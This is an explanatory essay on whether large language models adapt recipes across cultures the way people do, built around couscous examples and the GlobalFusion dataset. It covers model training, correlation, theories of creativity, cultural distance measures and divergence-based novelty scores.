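# Do large language models reflect cultural differences in what counts as novel?

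## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to write things like recipes and stories. Some of this work is cultural adaptation, which means making a new version of a cultural product, such as a dish or a story, for another community. The question is whether language models change these products the way people do when adapting them, and whether what the models add is new by the standards of a particular community or merely unusual.

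Couscous makes a convenient case. Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2025), in *Crossing Boundaries*, print two couscous recipes from English-language websites. The Moroccan one calls for lamb with Moroccan spice, then onion, garlic, red pepper, carrot, tomatoes and peas. The other, "Jamaican Chicken Couscous", has the cook boil pineapple with salt, stir in the couscous, and serve it with fried chicken in jerk seasoning. Morocco is the origin country here, the country the dish comes from, and Jamaica is the target country, the one whose version someone is making. (The word "Jamaican" comes from the recipe's title. Whoever wrote it may never have been to Jamaica, so "adaptation" has to cover versions that people merely attribute to another community.)

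These two recipes share little beyond the couscous and the oil. But one recipe doesn't define Moroccan couscous, and the authors collected 167 Moroccan recipes for comparison. Human recipes like these, from a dish's country of origin, are called reference recipes. In a follow-up, *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2026) compares human Jamaican adaptations and a model's Jamaican version with the Moroccan references. The human adaptations balance ingredients from both cuisines, while the model's recipe relies mostly on Jamaican ingredients and reuses very little of the Moroccan dish.

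*Culinary Crossroads*, by Hu, Morales-Garzón and colleagues, says that a recipe adaptation should suit the target culture and also keep the essence of the original dish. A reader who cared only about how unusual the result looks might prefer the model's version. The couscous example is an illustration chosen for the paper, so it is weak evidence, but it shows what kind of difference to look for.

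### How developers train a language model

A model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run huge amounts of text through the model. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. The result is a base model, which continues text instead of answering questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that base models are generally not yet fit for practical use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with "What is the capital of Germany?", since one quiz question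 often follows another.

Post-training is all training after pretraining. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, summarizes its main parts as teaching form, then taste, then judgment.

Instruction tuning teaches a model the form its answers should take. Developers keep the same next-token objective but train the model on example requests paired with good answers. When asked for the capital of France, the model now replies that it is Paris.

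Taste comes from preference tuning. Human or machine judges compare several answers to the same request. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to turn those comparisons into a single score for any answer. Finally the language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Put compactly, training looks for the model π that maximises

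E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where x is a request, y is the model's answer, and r is the score. The second term is a penalty: KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, the model as it stood before this stage, and a larger β holds it closer to that starting point. The formula contains no term for a community. If the tastes of cooks in Kingston count for anything in the score, that is because the judges held those tastes or had instructions to consider them.

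Safety tuning mostly uses the same methods with different examples and judgments. Lambert identifies it as an early use of preference methods, which made models both helpful and harmless. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical mixture of rewards, some for helpfulness, mathematics, coding, reasoning and multilingual ability, and others for reducing harmful output.

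Reasoning training (Verma's "judgment") replaces the judges' taste with a check that a computer can run, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. No such check exists for a dish like Jamaican couscous. Models that get a lot of reasoning training usually write out long intermediate working before they answer.

Post-training may be extensive enough to affect how a model adapts to different cultures. According to what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, post-training mainly draws out abilities the base model already has. If so, it could reveal a pattern of cultural adaptation only if pretraining had already created it. But Lambert thinks this theory is likely to hold only for light post-training. For DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, reinforcement learning took about 147,000 hours of processor time, roughly 5% of the 2.8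 million used for pretraining, and post-training at the leading companies has grown a great deal since.

### Size and languages

A model's size is its number of parameters. Gemma 3, a family of models from Google DeepMind, comes in versions with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. More parameters allow a model to capture more of the patterns in its training text, but models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. Google DeepMind trained the smallest Gemma 3 on 2 trillion tokens and the largest on 14 trillion, so comparing the two also means comparing different amounts of training text.

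Multilingual training means training on text in many languages. The 27-billion-parameter version of *Gemma 2* (2024) was trained on 13 trillion tokens of mostly English data, and its developers did not train it specifically for strong multilingual ability. For Gemma 3, they added more text in other languages, including passages paired with their translations, and adjusted for the imbalance between languages. They also added images and used a new post-training recipe, so comparing Gemma 3 with Gemma 2 does not cleanly isolate the effect of the multilingual data.

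The language of a prompt is separate from the language of the training text, since a model trained mostly on English can receive a question in Arabic. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) treats them as two influences, each of which can affect the answers. A test that uses only English prompts can show whether multilingual training helps a model write in English about other cultures, but not what the same model would do in Arabic.

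### What a correlation coefficient tells us

Much of the evidence consists of correlations between cultural distance and scores for cultural novelty. Cultural distance is how far apart two countries are in values, language, religion or geography. Cultural novelty is how new a version of a product is relative to what a given community already knows of that product. For recipes, researchers compute the novelty score from the divergence between the words of an adaptation and those of the reference recipes. Divergence measures how different two distributions of words are.

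Suppose that each adaptation i has a cultural distance xᵢ and a novelty score yᵢ, with averages x̄ and ȳ. The usual (Pearson) correlation coefficient is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

The numerator increases when adaptations between distant countries have above-average novelty and decreases when they have below-average novelty. The denominator rescales the result to between −1 and 1. A positive r means that novelty tends to rise with distance, and a negative r means that it tends to fall. If r is near zero, a straight line through the points is of little use for predicting one from the other.

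The coefficient does not depend on the overall level of novelty, because adding the same amount to every novelty score leaves r unchanged. A model could therefore write recipes far more novel than any human's and still match the human correlation, or match the human average for novelty and show no correlation between novelty and distance. How novel the recipes are and whether their novelty follows distance are separate questions that are easily confused.

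The square of r gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so an r of 0.3 accounts for 9% of it. Researchers usually also report a p-value, which is the probability of getting a correlation at least that strong by chance if there were really none. With enough data, almost any correlation will have a low p-value. In the 2025 recipe study by Carichon and colleagues, two of the novelty scores have a correlation of only 0.067, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. Yet the p-value has more than a hundred zeros after the decimal point, because the study covers about 100,000 recipes. "Statistically significant" in this literature means that a relation is probably not zero, and readers need to look at the size of r to judge whether it is large enough to matter.

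### Three meanings of cultural representativeness

*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined "culture". Each tested some stand-in for it. Researchers who call a model culturally representative, aligned or competent may therefore mean quite different abilities.

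The simplest form of cultural understanding is knowing facts about a culture. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests of this knowledge, including BLEnD, which has questions on everyday life in 16 cultures, and CulturalBench, which has multiple-choice questions covering 45 countries. Such tests are easy to mark, but *CulturALL* (2026) objects that they measure what a model has stored, not whether it can apply that knowledge in a realistic situation.

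Other researchers take a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered, such as the World Values Survey or the one by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, put its questions to the model, and compare the model's answers with each country's. One of Hofstede's items asks how important it would be for an ideal job to leave enough time for home life. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) describes this method as the main way researchers have judged cultural sensitivity. The method is attractive because values, as *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) argues, guide and justify behaviour, so they might carry over from one situation to another where isolated facts would not. However, Carichon and colleagues point out that small changes in a question's wording can substantially shift a model's measured alignment. A more basic doubt is whether a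 model has any stable set of values to measure.

Then there is creating as the members of a culture do. Asked for a Jamaican couscous, does the model keep roughly what a human adapter would keep and change what a human adapter would change? This is the sense that matters here, and neither a quiz nor a questionnaire measures it. Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, draw the line between knowledge of a culture and skill in using that knowledge when writing for someone, and they conclude that measures of the two do not correlate. (Strictly, they compared texts that models wrote for different nationalities with human survey data, and not with the same models' own survey answers. The distinction survives the quibble.)

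An example from van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, shows how a model could know about a culture but fail to apply that knowledge. If someone asks what food they can get at a football game, the natural answer in the United States is hot dogs and nachos, while in Japan it may be gyoza and yakisoba. A model could pass a quiz on all four foods and still suggest nachos to a spectator in Osaka. Van Liemt and colleagues themselves measure whether a model's description of a country gives each part of its culture, such as cuisine or customs, the weight that residents give it. Writing such a description is closer to creating than answering a quiz is, but it still doesn't require the model to adapt something for the culture.

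### The argument

The 2026 recipe study supplies most of the material for an argument that runs as follows.

1. What counts as novel depends on the community.
2. Human adaptations diverge more from the original as the cultural distance between origin country and target country grows.
3. Model adaptations do not.
4. Model size, tuning and multilingual training do not change this.
5. So training objectives must change.

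Premise 1 is about people and would hold even if language models did not exist. Without this premise, there would be little reason to measure novelty against one country's recipes instead of all recipes.

Premise 2 describes the human baseline, and the seriousness of the models' failure in premise 3 depends on how strong that human relation is. A model that ignores cultural distance misses a lot if human novelty follows that distance closely, but little if the relation is weak, however consistently the failure appears. It also matters whether the human recipes record how members of a culture actually cook or how English-language websites label their dishes.

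Premise 4 is that something makes no difference, which is hard to establish from a handful of models. Developers rarely change one thing at a time. A larger model has usually seen more text, and a newer one has usually had both more languages and more post-training, so harm from one change could cancel out a benefit from another. The premise also groups together several training stages that could fail for unrelated reasons. Instruction tuning data may contain no examples of a good adaptation, while reasoning training rewards a different kind of answer.

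Premise 5 follows from the first four only if the human pattern is worth reproducing and only a new objective would reproduce it. Neither is obvious. Carichon and colleagues write that current scaling strategies and training objectives largely overlook cultural diversity, which is a milder claim than that objectives must change. A cook who wants a surprising dinner may not care whether its novelty reflects the distance between Rabat and Kingston. Developers could also keep the objective and change the pretraining text, or leave training alone and give the model better material when it writes, as Hu and colleagues do by retrieving real recipes from the target cuisine. If either of those were enough, premise 5 could be false even if premises 1 to 4 were true.

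## Why the same thing is novel in one culture and ordinary in another

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, counts an idea or object, such as a cooking recipe, as creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She uses "new" in two senses. An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who thinks of it, and H-creative (H for historical) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The comparison is P-creative because the girl thought of it herself, but it isn't H-creative because Shakespeare made it first.

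Neither meaning covers a dish that is new only to people in a particular place. Suppose a restaurant in Rabat starts serving the Jamaican couscous with pineapple and jerk chicken. The cook found the recipe on a website, so the idea isn't new to the cook or to history, but it is probably new to almost everyone who eats there.

Novelty is always relative to some group of people. For P-creativity the group is one person, and for H-creativity it is everyone who has ever lived. A community falls in between, but Boden's test needs adjusting to work for one. A large city nearly always has someone who has been to Kingston, and in Rabat that one person would make jerk couscous "not new" to the whole city. Novelty for a community therefore has to be a matter of degree, depending on how common an idea is among the things people there know. Carichon and colleagues treated novelty this way in their 2025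 study, using reference recipes to represent what a community knows.

Which part of the dish is new depends on the community. The pineapple and jerk seasoning are new to a diner in Rabat but ordinary to one in Kingston, who may find the couscous new instead. Comparing the dish with Moroccan reference recipes shows only what is new to Moroccans.

Surprise and value depend on the community too. Boden describes three kinds of surprise: at something unlikely, such as an outsider winning the Derby; at an unexpected idea that turns out to fit a familiar style; and at an idea that had seemed impossible. The second and third are possible only for someone who already has a style of thinking, and people mostly pick up their styles (one of Boden's examples is nouvelle cuisine) from their own culture or peer group. Boden also writes in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010),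 an essay for the National Humanities Center, that aesthetic values vary across cultures and change over time, which is why many arguments about creativity are really disagreements about value.

### Different knowledge or different standards

Two communities could therefore disagree about a dish for two reasons. They might know different things, so the dish is new to one and not to the other. Or they might agree on how new it is but disagree on whether that makes it creative. Premise 1 depends only on the difference in knowledge. Psychologists who study culture and creativity have mostly looked for differences in standards for creativity, and the evidence for those is mixed.

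These standards are called implicit theories, which *Conceptualizing Creativity* (2016) describes as ideas that ordinary people such as teachers and parents hold, often without being able to define them. Paletz and Peng (2008), whom Carichon and colleagues cite, studied the roles of novelty and appropriateness in these theories across countries. Loewenstein and Mueller (2016), in *Implicit theories of creative ideas*, treat culture as a guide to which ideas people consider creative. A common summary of this field is that people in East Asia give usefulness more weight than novelty, while people in the West do the reverse. If so, judges in Beijing and Los Angeles could agree that jerk couscous is new and still disagree about whether it is creative.

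In *Creativity in Drawings of Geometric Shapes* (Chen, Kasof and colleagues, 2002), Chinese and European American judges agreed closely when they rated the same drawings. Fifty European American and 48 Chinese students drew pictures titled "Triangle", "Rectangle" and "Circle". Eight Chinese and six European American students then rated the 294 drawings from 1 to 5 for creativity, uniqueness, technical quality and how much they liked them. The judges used their own idea of creativity and did not know where a drawing came from. This method is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile championed as a way to measure creativity without imposing a definition. Amabile had doubted that it would work across cultures or periods. She did not expect Italian Renaissance painters to agree with modern American artists about Impressionist pictures. Both groups of judges in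 the experiment tended to prefer drawings that put the shape into some context, and both liked best the drawings they found most creative.

Two features of the design weaken this result as evidence against premise 1. The researchers chose geometric shapes partly because these should mean much the same thing in both countries, so the experiment is a poor test of how people judge culturally loaded products like couscous. More importantly, every judge looked through all 98 drawings for a shape before rating any of them, so both groups had the same recent examples to compare each drawing with. If novelty depends on what people already know, judges who have just seen the same 98 triangles should largely agree about which ones are unusual. The experiment is good evidence that cultures can share standards, but it provides little evidence about what happens when people bring different knowledge to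 the same object.

Earlier studies mostly asked which nationality is more creative, and the findings Chen and colleagues list conflict. In 1978 Ball and Torrance reported that Chinese and other East Asian participants scored higher than Americans and Europeans on a test of visual perspective. A later study of people of all ages found that Americans scored higher than Hong Kong Chinese in divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. In 1995 Rudowicz, Lok and Kitto found that Hong Kong children scored higher than American children on the drawing part of a standard creativity test but lower on the verbal part. Chen and colleagues blame small samples, outdated comparison data and what psychologists call an imposed etic, in which researchers use one culture's standard of a creative answer to mark people in another. Researchers who do this overlook premise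 1, so the conflict among these scores is not evidence against it.

*The Impact of Culture on Creativity* (Chua, Roth and Lemoine, 2015) provides evidence from outside the laboratory, using records from an online platform where companies run contests for product and advertising ideas that anyone in the world can enter. Chua told Singapore Management University that entering a contest showed motivation to be creative and winning showed creative success. The study's main variable was cultural tightness, meaning how strong a country's social norms are and how little its people tolerate departures from them. In an LSE Business Review article, the researchers describe Singapore, Malaysia and India as tight countries and the Netherlands, Brazil and Israel as loose ones.

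People from tight countries were less likely to enter foreign contests and less likely to win them, and this disadvantage grew with the cultural distance between their country and the audience's. Companies in tight countries were also less receptive to ideas from abroad. The effect reversed when the audience was culturally closer. For example, a Turkish retailer that invites ideas from around the world is more likely to pick a Turkish one, presumably because someone who grew up with the local rules knows which ones an advertisement can bend.

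Carichon and colleagues cite this study for the claim that culturally distant ideas can seem more novel but less appropriate. That interpretation is reasonable, but neither entering nor winning a contest is a rating of novelty. A foreign entry may have lost because it was too new, because it wasn't new enough, or because it broke a rule its maker didn't know. People also chose which contests to enter, so the losers are not a random sample of foreigners. The study does support the claim that the same person's ideas fare differently with different national audiences, and that cultural distance affects how they fare.

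### Unfamiliar, original, authentic, various

Everyday speech has several words close in meaning to "novel", but they don't always apply to the same things. For *Consumer-driven definition of traditional food products and innovation in traditional foods*, Guerrero, Guàrdia and colleagues (2009) ran two focus groups, one rural and one urban, in each of six countries (Belgium, France, Italy, Norway, Poland and Spain) and analysed what people said about tradition and innovation. Participants associated innovation with five themes: novelty and change, variety, processing and technology, origin and ethnicity, and convenience.

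People in the six countries had similar ideas of what a traditional food is, but differed somewhat more about innovation. Carichon and colleagues cite the study to support the claim that cultural differences are especially visible with food. The study only partly supports that claim, and two groups of about seven people can't establish how a whole country thinks.

Variety and novelty emerged as separate themes. For example, a cook who changes two of the vegetables in Moroccan couscous may create a combination that appears in none of the 167 reference recipes, but a Moroccan would see another version of a familiar dish. No obvious number of substitutions turns variety into novelty, so any sensible measure has to compare the change with how much the reference recipes already differ from one another.

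Whether something is unfamiliar depends on what a person has come across. In a later survey covering the same six countries, Polish respondents strongly associated traditional food with a long history but not with being eaten often, which suggests that everyday dishes of the past had become food for special occasions. A young person in Warsaw might never have tasted one of these dishes. It would be unfamiliar to that person, and perhaps to most people of the same age, but not new to Poland.

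Originality depends on where an idea came from. Someone who copies a Kingston recipe word for word and cooks it in Rabat brings the community something new without having had an original idea. Boden's twelve-year-old is the reverse case, at least if the people around her know Shakespeare. She thought of the comparison herself, but they won't find it new.

A version of a dish is authentic if people accept it as the real thing, so it can be both novel and authentic. Seffa, a sweet Moroccan couscous with sugar, cinnamon and almonds, would look highly novel compared with reference recipes for lamb and vegetables, but few Moroccans would call it inauthentic. Novelty and authenticity still often conflict in practice. Some of Guerrero's participants thought that innovation could damage a food's traditional character. In *Innovations in traditional foods*, Vanhonacker, Kühne and colleagues found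 in a survey of 4,828 Europeans that people's acceptance of an innovation was linked to how they thought it would affect that character.

### How a food becomes traditional

If novelty is a departure from what a community knows, the starting point can change, because people make traditions, sometimes quickly. *The Invention of Tradition*, a collection of essays edited by the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger, argues that many customs that seem ancient are fairly recent, and that some were deliberately invented. *How to Make a National Cuisine* (1988), by the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, describes how cookbooks for India's urban middle class brought regional dishes together into a cuisine that readers could recognise as Indian.

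The European focus groups disagreed about whether a tradition can move to another country. Participants in every country said that a tradition can't be exported, and that a local speciality becomes an ordinary product once it leaves its region. But some also said that a country can adopt a tradition from elsewhere, and gave couscous in France as an example. People might therefore call couscous traditional in France as well as in its country of origin.

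Governments also help decide what counts as traditional. Poland had no more than a dozen foods on the European Union's registers of protected regional and traditional products in May 2011, and 36 four years later. The traditions behind the new entries presumably already existed, but producers had since applied for the label and officials had granted it.

Cultural novelty is still real, since a diner in Paris either knows couscous or doesn't, whatever the history of how it got there. But the baseline for what counts as novel changes, and people's choices helped shape it. English-language recipe websites, somewhat like the cookbooks Appadurai studied, group dishes under a country's name for readers who often live elsewhere. The "Moroccan" couscous they describe may be partly a product of that grouping.

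### Countries are not cultures

Nearly all the evidence so far sorts people by country, which is convenient but crude. Chen and colleagues began with 248 students in the United States, including 74 European Americans, 96 Asian Americans and 39 Latinos. To keep ethnicity from confounding the comparison, they excluded everyone who wasn't European American. That is defensible in an experiment, but it meant that 30% of the sample stood for American culture as a whole. Rudowicz and her colleagues found different scores among children in Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore, whom a researcher might easily have grouped together as "Chinese". Chua later worked with other co-authors to map cultural tightness across 31 provinces of China, which would have had little point if tightness were the same throughout the country.

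Differences within a country may well be larger than differences between countries. Suppose that recipes from two countries have average novelty scores 3 points apart, and that scores within each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10 points. Only about 2% of the total variation then lies between the countries. If someone picks one recipe from each at random, the one from the country with the higher average will have the higher score about 58% of the time. With 1,000 recipes from each country, though, the difference between the averages would be unmistakable. So a difference between countries can be real and still be nearly useless for predicting what a particular cook will do or what a particular diner will find new. Premise 1 is therefore still defensible as a claim about communities on average, but not as a claim about each of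 their members.

Migrants and their children are harder to classify because they may belong to more than one culture. Someone who grew up in Kingston with Moroccan parents may know most of what both communities know about food. A dish is new to that person only if it is new to both communities, so fewer dishes will be new to them than to either community, rather than some number in between. They are also well placed to write adaptations. A dataset that lists their recipes under one nationality will treat dishes that were ordinary in their homes as bold cross-cultural adaptations.

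The definition of cultural novelty that Carichon and colleagues use needs only a label that ties a text to a community. The label can be a country, but they mention religion as another possibility. Countries are practical because researchers have already worked out numerical distances between them, but a country label often assigns a person to the wrong community. Random errors of this kind usually pull a correlation towards zero, so when a study finds only a weak relation between novelty and the distance between two countries, the relation between actual communities could be stronger.

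## Measuring novelty between cultures, and what human recipes show

To test premise 2, that the novelty of human adaptations grows with cultural distance, a researcher needs to measure the cultural distance between the two countries and the novelty of the recipe for each adaptation. Carichon and colleagues took their distances from existing social science and built the novelty scores themselves. How they chose the distances and built the scores affects what a correlation between the two can mean.

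### Four distances between countries

Their couscous recipes include a Mauritanian version (n'gommou), a Jamaican jerk couscous and a "One Pan Creamy Thai-Inspired Peanut Chicken Couscous". The simplest way to order these is by geographical distance, which the researchers measure between capitals. Nouakchott is about 2,000 km from Rabat, Kingston about 7,100 and Bangkok about 10,700.

The distance in values comes from a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from survey answers. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), one axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how independently of their kin people plan their lives. Ten survey questions fix a country's position. One of them, which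 Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, give as an example, asks whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be good, bad or neither. Carichon and colleagues follow Tao's group in taking the straight-line distance between two countries on the map:

d = √[ (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ]

Two countries one unit apart on one axis and two units apart on the other are therefore about 2.24 units apart. None of the ten questions is about food, so any link between this distance and cooking must be indirect.

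The researchers measure the linguistic distance between two countries as the distance between their closest major languages, on a scale from 1 (the same language) to 5 (languages from different families). A language counts as major if more than a fifth of the population can speak it or if it has special official status. India and Britain are therefore at the minimum distance, because English has official status in India, although most Indians speak another language at home.

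Religious distance works much the same way, on a scale from the same denomination to different families of religion. It can differ sharply from geographic distance. Madrid is less than 800 km from Rabat and Jamaica is across the Atlantic, but Spain and Jamaica are both mostly Christian, so by religion they are about equally far from Morocco. The data are also old. The language figures mostly date from the 1990s, and the religion figures are forecasts for 2000 based on trends in the 1980s, though a country's mix of languages and religions changes slowly.

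These measures came from research on business and trade. Dow and Karunaratna, for example, tested how differences in language, religion, education and political systems related to trade flows among 38 nations. The distances are also related to one another. *Ancestry, Language and Culture* found that linguistic, religious and values distances all increase with ancestral distance, which was measured genetically. If recipe novelty correlates with all four distances, that is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be.

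### Objections to cultural distance

Management researchers had long used cultural distance to explain where and how companies invest abroad. In *Cultural Distance Revisited*, Shenkar (2001) objected that the concept rests on hidden assumptions, including that distance is symmetrical, so that Morocco is as far from Jamaica as Jamaica is from Morocco. People may not experience cultural distance that way. Selmer, Chiu and Shenkar (2007), in *Cultural distance asymmetry in expatriate adjustment*, compared German expatriates in the United States with American expatriates in Germany. The Germans were better adjusted, both socially and psychologically, even after the researchers allowed for time spent abroad, and a symmetrical distance can't explain that difference. In *Distance without direction* (2012), Zaheer, Schomaker and Nachum build on Shenkar's criticism and recommend that researchers keep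 track of direction.

The direction of comparison matters for recipes too. The data of Carichon and colleagues include Italian lasagna and Mexican lasagna as separate dishes, each with its own reference recipes. A Mexican lasagna may be very novel by Italian standards while an Italian lasagna is only slightly novel by Mexican ones. The cultural distance is the same in both directions, so it can't explain any gap between the two novelty scores.

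Researchers also often assume discordance, meaning that a greater difference always produces a worse fit. In cooking, this would mean that people farther away always change a dish more, which isn't obvious. A neighbouring country may have its own old version of couscous that owes little to Morocco's, and a cook in a distant country with no couscous tradition may follow a Moroccan recipe closely.

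Another objection, made by Harzing (2016) in *Should we distance ourselves from the cultural distance concept?*, is that many apparent effects of cultural distance are really effects of particular countries. If a study covers companies from many countries that invest in China, "distance from China" may stand for other facts about the investors' home countries. Harzing and Markus Pudelko reviewed more than 90 publications on how companies enter foreign markets. In every one, they judged the home or host country to be at least as likely an explanation as cultural distance. They then studied over 800 foreign subsidiaries, with fifteen home countries and nine host countries, and found that distance explained very little once they took the countries into account.

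Shenkar, Luo and Yeheskel, in *From "distance" to "friction"*, propose replacing cultural distance with "friction", which focuses on what happens when people from two cultures meet. For a recipe, that would mean asking who adapted it, for whom, and with what ingredients. No large recipe collection records this information, which is one reason researchers keep using distances.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

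To score novelty, Carichon and colleagues first reduce each recipe to its words. They keep only nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers from the description and put each word in its dictionary form, so that "tossed" and "toss" count as the same word. That leaves about 70 words per recipe. They then compute how often each word occurs as a share of the total. Call these shares P for the reference recipes taken together and Q for the new recipe. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both with a mixture of the two, M:

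JSD(P, Q) = π₁ · KL(P ‖ M) + π₂ · KL(Q ‖ M), where M = π₁P + π₂Q

KL(P ‖ M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

Here pᵢ and mᵢ are the shares of word i in P and M, and the weights π₁ and π₂ add up to 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also used as a penalty in preference tuning. The KL divergence between P and Q would be infinite whenever the new recipe contained a word missing from the references, as almost every recipe does. Comparing each distribution with the mixture M avoids this problem because M contains every word from both.

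Suppose that Moroccan couscous recipes used only four words, and that two cooks changed them as follows.

| Word | Moroccan references | Version that keeps carrot | Version that keeps only couscous |
|---|---|---|---|
| couscous | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| carrot | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| lamb | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| cumin | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| pineapple | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| jerk | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| thyme | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

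In the version with carrot, the references (P) and the new recipe (Q) each have a weight of one half in the mixture (M). Lamb has a share of 0.2 in the references and 0 in the new recipe, so its share in the mixture is 0.1. It adds 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.2 to KL(P ‖ M), and cumin adds the same. Couscous and carrot add nothing because their shares are the same in the references and the new recipe, so KL(P ‖ M) is 0.4. Pineapple and jerk bring KL(Q ‖ M) to 0.4 as well, so the divergence, which is the average of the two, is 0.40. For the version that keeps only couscous, it is 0.60.

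In this example, the divergence equals the share of the text that the cook replaced, because each word either keeps its share or disappears. Changing the words' shares raises the divergence much less than replacing words does. A recipe that uses the same four words as the references, but halves the share of couscous to 0.2 and doubles the share of lamb to 0.4, scores only about 0.05.

With equal weights, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for recipes with no words in common. Carichon and colleagues write that their weights are proportional to the sizes of the two texts. An average dish has 61 reference recipes, or about 4,200 words, so a single new recipe would get a weight below 2% and could score at most about 0.12, even if it shared no words with the references. With two references, the maximum would be about 0.93. Proportional weights should therefore make divergence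 fall steeply as the number of references rises, but in the published results it rises slightly, so the weights actually used may have been closer to equal.

These measures ignore word meaning. "Cilantro" and "coriander leaf" are the same herb, but an American recipe that uses one name diverges from a British recipe that uses the other. More sophisticated methods represent words with similar meanings by similar numbers. The researchers deliberately avoided these methods, partly because the representations often come from language models. Using them to judge a language model's recipes would make it hard to tell whether a result came from the recipes or from the model used to measure them. That is a good reason to use a simple method, but it leaves differences in spelling and vocabulary in the scores.

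### The five novelty measures

Newness counts the words that have become markedly more or less common. The divergence is a sum over words, so each word makes its own contribution:

cᵢ = −mᵢ log₂ mᵢ + π₁ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ + π₂ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Newness = 0.8 · (A / N) + 0.2 · (D / N)

N is the number of words in the new recipe. Among words that contribute more than a threshold, A is the number that are more common in the new recipe than in the references, and D is the number that are less common. The researchers set the threshold by comparing each reference recipe with all the others, so a word counts only if it stands out more than words usually do among recipes from the origin country. In the couscous version that includes carrot, the words "pineapple", "jerk", "lamb" and "cumin" each contribute 0.1. If the threshold is below 0.1, two of the recipe's four words have appeared and two words have disappeared,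 so newness is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The researchers chose the weights 0.8 and 0.2 to favour words that appear.

Uniqueness is the plain divergence from the references taken together:

Uniqueness = JSD(P, Q)

It compares a recipe with an average Moroccan couscous, which may not resemble anything a Moroccan cook has made. Difference compares the new recipe with each of the R reference recipes separately:

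Difference = (number of reference recipes m with JSD(Pₘ, Q) ≥ ε) / R

The threshold ε is the average divergence between the reference recipes. A difference score of 0.9 means that the new recipe is at least ε away from nine out of ten of them. Suppose Moroccans cooked couscous in a savoury style and a sweet style equally often. A recipe that took half its words from each style would be close to the average and score low on uniqueness, but it could be far from every actual recipe and score high on difference.

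The two surprise measures look at combinations of words. For each pair of words, the researchers compute the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is positive when the words occur close together more often than chance would produce:

PMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

"Close together" means within a window of three words. New surprise then measures how many of the pairings in a recipe are missing from the references:

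New surprise = (1 / N) Σ sₐᵦ, where sₐᵦ = 1 if the new recipe links a and b but the references do not, and 0 otherwise

Here N scales the count to the size of the recipe. Pairs of words that the references don't contain at all also count. A recipe can score on new surprise using only familiar words, for example by putting cinnamon next to fish when Moroccan recipes for the dish contain both but never together. An unfamiliar word usually creates a new pairing with each of its neighbours.

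Divergent surprise covers only the K words that the new recipe shares with the references:

Divergent surprise = (1 / K) Σ JSD(PMI of word k in the references, PMI of word k in the new recipe)

It measures how much the typical neighbours of familiar words have changed. For example, the word "couscous" has quite different neighbours in the printed Jamaican and Moroccan recipes. In the Jamaican recipe, the cook stirs couscous into boiling pineapple. In the Moroccan one, the cook spoons a vegetable sauce over the couscous and serves sliced lamb on top.

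The five scores overlap only partly. Uniqueness and difference correlate at 0.393, and the two surprise measures at 0.459. Recipes that score high on uniqueness tend to score low on divergent surprise (r = −0.325), probably because length affects the two scores in opposite directions. Divergent surprise rises as recipes get longer (r = 0.56), whereas uniqueness falls (r = −0.524) because a short text can't contain many of the words in the references. Carichon and colleagues take the weak overlap as evidence that each measure captures a different aspect of novelty. That may be true, but some of the disagreement probably comes from recipe length rather than novelty.

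### GlobalFusion

The human recipes come from a dataset called GlobalFusion. To build it, the researchers started with RecipeNLG, a collection of more than 2 million recipes, and kept the 135,385 whose titles included a country or nationality. They then selected by hand 500 dishes from 54 origin countries. On average, a dish has 61 reference recipes and 209 adaptations from 19 countries, for a total of 104,710 adaptations across the dataset.

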